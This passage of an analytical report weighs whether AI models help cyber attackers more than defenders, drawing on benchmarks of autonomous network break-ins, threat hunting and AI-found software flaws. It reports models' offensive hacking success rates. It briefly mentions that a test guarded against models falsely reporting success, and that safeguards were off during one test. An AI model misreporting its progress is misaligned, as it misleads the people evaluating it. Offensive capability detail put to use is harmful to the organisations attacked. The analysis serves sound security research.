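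The company's claims about speed call for more caution. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent was 11 times faster than human experts across 54 challenges. Three of the seven categories (reverse engineering, forensics and robotics) account for 88% of the time the humans took. In the other four, the humans took about 42 hours and the agent about 31, so the agent was only 1.4 times as fast.

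The human times are also odd. People took almost ten days in total on the challenges rated "very easy" but about three hours on those rated "insane", perhaps because the clock kept running while they slept or did something else. The agent took nearly five hours on the "insane" challenges, longer than the people did. It was also slower than people at exploiting software, one of the two skills in which Anthropic later said Mythos Preview excelled.

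### Comparisons with experts

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models with experts more systematically, using the time experts need for self-contained tasks such as exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours.

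If a model reliably finishes a task that takes an expert a day, it has at least matched an expert on that task. But six tasks are a small sample, and AISI timed only a few people on them. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the capture-the-flag tasks that AISI rates as expert-level, but AISI doesn't say how often experts solve them.

These results also show that Mythos Preview is a poor stand-in for earlier models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years, but Mythos Preview arrived about six months after Sonnet 4.5.

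Companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software report more mixed results. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already checked their code with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

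Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The conclusion about earlier models supports Kumar's argument, because Opus 4.6 is one of them. People may also deserve some credit for the models' results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that users testing such models on real systems found the models may still need significant human expertise to work well.

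### The Cyber Weapon Index

A criminal who wants to steal a company's data has to do more than find a flaw in its software. In September 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen published a ranking of 18 models that covers the whole break-in. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the two tests behind it. One measures whether a model can find flaws in finished software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far the model gets through an attack on a Windows network, with and without a stolen employee login. The ranking uses the average of the two scores.

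Each model controlled an attacking computer directly, without a harness. Booz Allen repeated each test and checked the models' progress against the network's logs, so a false report of success couldn't earn points. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Finding flaws | Break-in | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the network |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the network |
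| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Moving to other machines |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of the network |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Stealing credentials |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 34 | Stealing credentials |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Getting in |

The Mythos model here appears to be Mythos 5, a later version than Mythos Preview. It was the only one of the 18 models that Booz Allen judged fully capable of a complete attack. Three others also gained control of the network, which seems to contradict that judgement, but the security writer Sanabria (2026) explains in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that they apparently did not do so reliably.

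Booz Allen had no people attempt either test, so the index can't show whether any model attacks better than most humans. It also includes none of the models that MSSP Alert names from Simbian's test, with the possible exception of Qwen3.5-397B, since Simbian did test a model from its developer, Alibaba. The index does show that 17 of the 18 models failed at attack too when the standard was a complete job done reliably and without help. That is similar to Simbian's result, in which none of the eleven models passed.

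Kumar's argument that models need "a sophisticated harness" also applies to attack. Booz Allen reports that a Claude Sonnet model with attack software around it rivalled Mythos, although Sonnet 5 came 15th on its own.

The ranking changed quickly. Within a week, Booz Allen published an addendum with newer models. As Sanabria reads the charts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos in completing the attack reliably. By the update of 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, three of which completed the attack reliably. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, having taken full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login. The best score by a Chinese model for the break-in had risen from 47 to 70.

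### Networks without defenders

Simbian tested how well models find intruders, but most attack tests have no defenders looking for the model. The Last Ones, for example, has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wouldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Booz Allen's test network, which it calls "defended", had sensors that detect intrusions. Booz Allen used the sensors' records to check the models' progress, but doesn't describe anyone responding to an alert. Sanabria assumes that no one did, and also criticises the index for leaving out what each attack cost. Booz Allen says that in separate tests, defences designed to mislead AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%. It gives no details of those tests and has an interest in the subject, since it sells technology to the American military. If the figure is even roughly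 right, scores from undefended networks greatly overstate how well models would do against an alert defender.

AISI's newest test is harder but still has no active defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

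Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the public can't expect the same help from the model. Even so, the result is a big advance on April, when Mythos Preview finished a much easier network in three attempts out of ten. GPT-6 Cyber also broke into most of the live systems in Cisco's Sec-ACE.

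Results on real products are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest group and had no success against fully hardened targets. Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with the 29% that Epoch AI lists for Mythos Preview. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If those tasks measure how well a model avoids detection, newer models have improved least at the skill that matters most against monitored targets.

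Criminals can do damage without an expert attacker. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, but that AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This allows people with ordinary skills to attack many more organisations.

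### The same models on both sides

By late 2026, several models had results for both attack and defence. The table compares attempts at complete break-ins with the guided investigation in BOTS v1 and the search of hacked servers in SecRespond.

| Model | Complete break-in | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average in The Last Ones | 78.2% for detection in SecRespond |
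| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 for the break-in in Booz Allen's index, without taking control | 93.9% of the points in BOTS v1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes in Zero Energy | 91.4% of the points in BOTS v1 |

On these results, all three models look like better defenders than attackers, the opposite of Kumar's conclusion. This comparison isn't fair, because completing half the steps of an attack and earning 78% of the marks for an investigation measure different things. But Kumar's comparison has the same weakness. He compared hunting through raw logs, which models do badly, with finding and exploiting flaws, which they do very well, and he gave a comparison with people only for the second.

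## Whether defence is harder than attack

Kumar's remarks to MSSP Alert and in Simbian's announcement amount to an argument with three premises:

- An attacker has a clear target and learns whether each attempt has worked.
- A defender has partial, noisy traces of the attacker and doesn't know how many there are.
- The same models do well at attack and badly at defence.

He concludes from these that defence is harder, and predicts that models will stay better at attack. If he is right, AI will probably keep helping attackers more than defenders.

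The premises about information are mostly right for threat hunting but much less so for other defensive jobs. The premise about models is weaker, partly because Kumar compared one model at attack with other models at defence. Even if all three premises were true, attackers wouldn't necessarily gain more from AI, because defenders can often win without doing the part that models do poorly.

### What each side can find out

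Kumar's best support for the claim that defence is harder comes from a critic of products like his. MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, dismisses AI agents for SOCs as a "band-aid" in *Machine Speed is a lie*, but agrees that a defensive agent has "a significantly harder job". For an attacking agent, each stage mostly either works or doesn't. A defending agent has to compare alerts, work out where the attacker is and what they have taken, and choose a response that doesn't shut down the business.

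An attacker who can easily tell whether an attempt worked can make up for a low success rate by trying again. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives an example from CyberGym, in which a model has to make vulnerable programs crash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of the programs with a limit of $2 each, and on 66.7% with 30 attempts each, which cost about $45 per program. The attacker can discard the failures without reading them, because a crash is obvious. A hunter who searched the same logs 30 times would have 30 lists of suspicious events and no quick way to tell which was right.

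But attackers can retry this easily only when they can practise in private, on their own copy of the program. Inside somebody else's network, an attacker doesn't know the layout at first and can't be sure nobody has noticed them. A failed attempt may set off an alarm. Most published attack tests had no active defenders, so the models could fail without consequences. The premise about clear feedback is therefore much stronger for finding flaws than for complete break-ins.

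Defenders can have an advantage because the organisation owns the network the attacker is trying to cross. MalwareTech calls this "home field advantage". Even an attacker who gets in through a previously unknown flaw has to take further steps, which the organisation can watch for. A model shares this advantage only if a harness gives it information about the network.

The evidence that the same models are better at attack than defence is weak. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on both and found no consistent gap, and refusals make the comparison in Cisco's Sec-ACE harder to interpret.

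Kumar's prediction that the gap will last is weaker still. He also told MSSP Alert that "if we don't invest aggressively in defense LLM, we'd be toast", which implies that investment could change the outcome. MalwareTech suspects that models are better at attack because AI companies have concentrated on finding unknown flaws, and thinks this could change if they worked more on defence. Anthropic's experience suggests that such work helps. A small team there trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and fix flaws, and the model matched or beat the more expensive Opus 4.1 in many security skills, although log hunting wasn't one of the skills the team chose. Simbian built its benchmark so that developers could train models on it, which would be pointless if the weakness were permanent.

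### Rare events and false alarms

The strongest reason to think hunting is hard, for people as well as models, is that malicious events are rare. Suppose a database holds 100,000 records, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector flags 99% of the malicious records and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 malicious records and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alerts would be false.

| | Records | Alarms |
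|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are correct. If an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, dismissing all 999 would take more than four working weeks.

In general, if M records are malicious and H are harmless, and the detector marks a share r of the malicious records and a share f of the harmless ones, then:

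- Share of alarms that are right = rM / (rM + fH)

Because H is so much larger than M, the share of correct alarms depends almost entirely on f, the error rate on harmless records. Catching all 100 malicious records instead of 99 would raise that share from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, and cutting f to 0.01% would raise it to about 91%.

The same detector does far better on a list of alerts. If ten of 500 alerts are real, it will mark about ten real ones and five harmless ones, so two thirds of its alarms will be right. Following up alerts is easier than hunting partly because whatever raised the alerts has already filtered out most of the harmless activity.

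An attacker can tolerate a success rate of 9%. If a model suggests 1,098 ways to crash a program and only 99 work, the attacker runs them all and keeps the 99, wasting some computing time on the rest.

It is hard to say whether today's models are accurate enough for hunting. In the laboratory part of *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, five models each judged 32 harmless cases from raw logs. Three made no mistakes, one reported two attacks that hadn't happened, and one reported seven. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, because a model that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of getting all 32 right. At that rate, it would raise almost 5,000 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless records.

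The calculation makes hunting look harder than it has to be, because it treats each record separately and checks it only once. If a second, equally accurate detector examined the 1,098 alarms, it would keep about 98 of the real ones and ten of the false ones, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, and often they won't. Both may flag a backup program that copies thousands of files as theft. But if 900 of the false alarms come from that one program, an analyst can dismiss them together.

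Rare events can't directly explain the April scores, though. The eleven models failed because they missed malicious events, and Simbian's pass mark didn't count false alarms. The detector in this example, with its recall of 99%, would pass easily unless its one miss was the only event under some tactic, even though ten out of eleven of its alarms would be false. The arithmetic of false alarms therefore supports Kumar's view of a real SOC better than his own benchmark does.

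### Succeeding once and finding everything

Security people often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to expect AI to help attackers more. This fairly describes keeping attackers out. Once an attacker is inside, the defender can have the advantage, because the attacker has to complete a series of steps unnoticed and the defender may need to notice only one. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 20% chance of spotting each, independently of the others, the defender has an 89% chance of spotting at least one.

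Simbian's test belongs to this later stage, but a model had to make far more than one find to pass. Most attack tests require only one working route. The table separates whether a task requires one success or many from whether it is attack or defence.

| | One success is enough | Most or all must be found |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Take over a network by any route: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts (AISI) | Find the 118 known flaws in five web applications: Claude Code found 17 with a plain instruction and 83 with tools and a set method (Dahiya and colleagues) |
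| Defence | Raise one correct alert in time: Simbian reported no such figure | Find at least half of the malicious events under every tactic: Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4.49% of all events (Simbian) |

Kumar compared attacks that needed one success with a defence that needed many. If an attack test used Simbian's rule, its results could be reported as showing that AI can't attack. A model would pass only if it found at least half of the flaws of every type. Claude Code would fail when given a plain instruction, and so would the version with fixed confirmation, which missed some categories entirely.

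If a defence test required a model to flag only one malicious event per campaign, a model with a 4.49% chance of flagging each event would pass 99% of the time on a campaign with 100 of them. That figure is too high, because a model that overlooks one record of an attack will probably overlook similar ones. Even so, Opus 4.6 might well pass such a test on most of the campaigns it failed.

Such a test would need a limit on false alarms. It would also need a deadline, because a correct alert the next morning would often come too late to prevent the damage. MalwareTech cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds.

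### Contests with AI on both sides

A more direct way to compare attack and defence is to have the same model do both at once. Alias Robotics, whose agent won a $50,000 hacking contest, tried this in 23 matches on the hacking practice platform Hack The Box (Balassone et al., 2025).

In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator's password for its own machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address. A team lost points if its machine's services stopped working. The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

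| What counts as success | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attack: capturing the flag that proves full control | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defence: fixing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: fixing a flaw and keeping every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: the same, and keeping the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

On the easiest definition of success, defenders did nearly twice as well as attackers, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running, because the agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When defenders had to keep the opponent out as well, attackers were ahead by 13 percentage points, but with so few matches that lead could easily be due to chance.

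Balassone and colleagues found no significant advantage for either side under the stricter definitions, but with 46 results, this is weak evidence that the sides are equal. Under the strictest definition of defence, the margin of error runs from a four-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

They also tightened the standard for defence in stages while keeping the easiest standard for attack. If attackers had to take full control and defenders had to meet all three conditions, defence would lead by seven to one. By the same statistical test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. A machine's owner might care only whether anyone got in. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, or 72%, though in most of those cases the defending agent hadn't met the conditions for a complete defence.

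The matches provide little evidence about threat hunting, because defence in them meant repairing a server. They also used only one model, for 15 minutes at a time, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. In a later paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who include Balassone, wrote that the matches "empirically refute" the view of Potter and her co-authors that AI influences attack more than defence. That goes too far, because the original paper explicitly didn't claim that its results held outside such contests, and much of the case that AI favours attackers concerns what happens outside them.

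### A hard task and a lasting disadvantage

Guo and colleagues argue that AI will help attackers more in the short term. Tools for finding or repairing flaws are also useful to attackers. Attackers can tolerate an unreliable model, because a failed attack does them little harm and they can try the same attack on thousands of targets. Defenders need reliability, since a bad patch can stop a hospital's computers from working. These reasons have little to do with which tasks models find difficult.

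Installing patches also takes time. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. A model that wrote a perfect patch within minutes would shorten that only slightly, and attackers could exploit the flaw until the patch was installed.

They also raise the possibility that attackers and defenders using AI find different flaws in the same program. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender finds and fixes 90, and an attacker independently finds ten. The chance that the defender has fixed all ten is only about one in three. If both sides tend to find the same obvious flaws first, the defender's chances are better.

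Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar argument about organisations in September. He said that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. According to MalwareTech, one reason is that the security operations centre (SOC) often can't disconnect machines or reset passwords itself and has to ask other departments, so the whole process can take days. Even if an AI recognises an attack instantly, the defence fails if the repair takes 30 minutes and the attacker moves on after 29.

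In these cases defenders would be at a disadvantage even if models were excellent at defence. But models being bad at a defensive task may not help attackers much if defenders can avoid the task.

In the earlier illustration, a program called upd.exe read passwords from LSASS. A Windows feature called Credential Guard moves login secrets out of LSASS into a protected area that such programs can't read. The attempt would still leave traces in the log, but the attacker would get nothing useful even if nobody found them. MalwareTech recommends preventive measures like this, none of which requires AI, over faster detection. The others are giving every machine a different administrator password and automatically disconnecting any machine where someone tries to steal credentials.

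Guo and colleagues also expect the balance to eventually shift towards defenders. They suggest that defenders could get early access to new models, use them to find and patch flaws systematically, and build software whose security they can prove mathematically. A year after they first published these suggestions, Anthropic tried early access on a large scale with Project Glasswing.

### Whether defenders can fix the flaws first

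Fixing a flaw has an advantage over hunting for attackers, because once users install the fix, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however good the attacker's model is. Both sides can use AI to look for flaws, so early access to new models gives defenders a chance to find the flaws first.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had concentrated on those organisations' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies without access.

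The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% to roughly 0.5%. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the share fell because more flaws were disclosed. For example, 14 exploited flaws are 1.4% of 1,000 disclosures but 0.5% of 2,800. The result is still encouraging for defenders, because publishing a flaw reveals it to attackers, and the additional disclosures don't seem to have led to additional attacks. Mosk couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes.

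Results for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, look much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them individually. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports what had happened to those:

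| Status on Anthropic's list | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the valid flaws they had heard about. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic's count of findings rose by almost 12,000, while its count of fixes rose by only 15.

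The two sets of results probably differ because they cover different software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's list includes only open-source projects, so it leaves out flaws that companies like Microsoft or Cisco fixed in their own products. Unlike volunteers, large companies can assign engineers to a sudden flood of reports. The list may also be out of date, since VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, twice as many as the list marked as fixed.

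Checking possible flaws takes longer than finding them. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws, and its staff had reviewed about 6,000. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them and who now have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and looked into 34. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet decided on nine. Fewer than a quarter of the reports he had settled were correct, so false alarms are a problem here too, even though defenders have the code.

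Attackers had exploited only two of VulnCheck's 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders had found the flaws before attackers did.

Defenders also have to patch the flaws they confirm, and Anthropic's experience with patching gives Kumar some support. Anthropic said in 2025 that patching is harder than finding flaws, because the model has to remove the flaw without changing what the program is supposed to do. Attackers don't have to preserve the program's behaviour. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without introducing a mistake. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in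 place. The six flaws were deliberately difficult, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary ones.

Defenders' head start may also be short. *Cybersecurity defenders might actually be winning*, a blog post from the security company Upwind, calls Glasswing the clearest example of defenders getting a new capability first. But it adds that researchers at another company, AISLE, reproduced some of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries with much smaller models that anyone can download.

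The record of attacks in 2026 partly supports both sides. In September, software companies were issuing patches at record rates, and there was no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain could soon face an unprecedented number of incidents, but also said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had still seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

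These statements are compatible because the attackers weren't using the newly discovered flaws. Martin reports that they used attack software written for authorised security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. According to CyberScoop's November article on the announcement, the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

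If so, most organisations can withstand today's AI-assisted attacks without a model that can pass Simbian's test, provided they install updates, limit who can log in to what, and act on the alerts they already get. Many don't, and the NCSC says AI is leaving them less room for error. Attackers are also improving. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation, including those that have coped so far.
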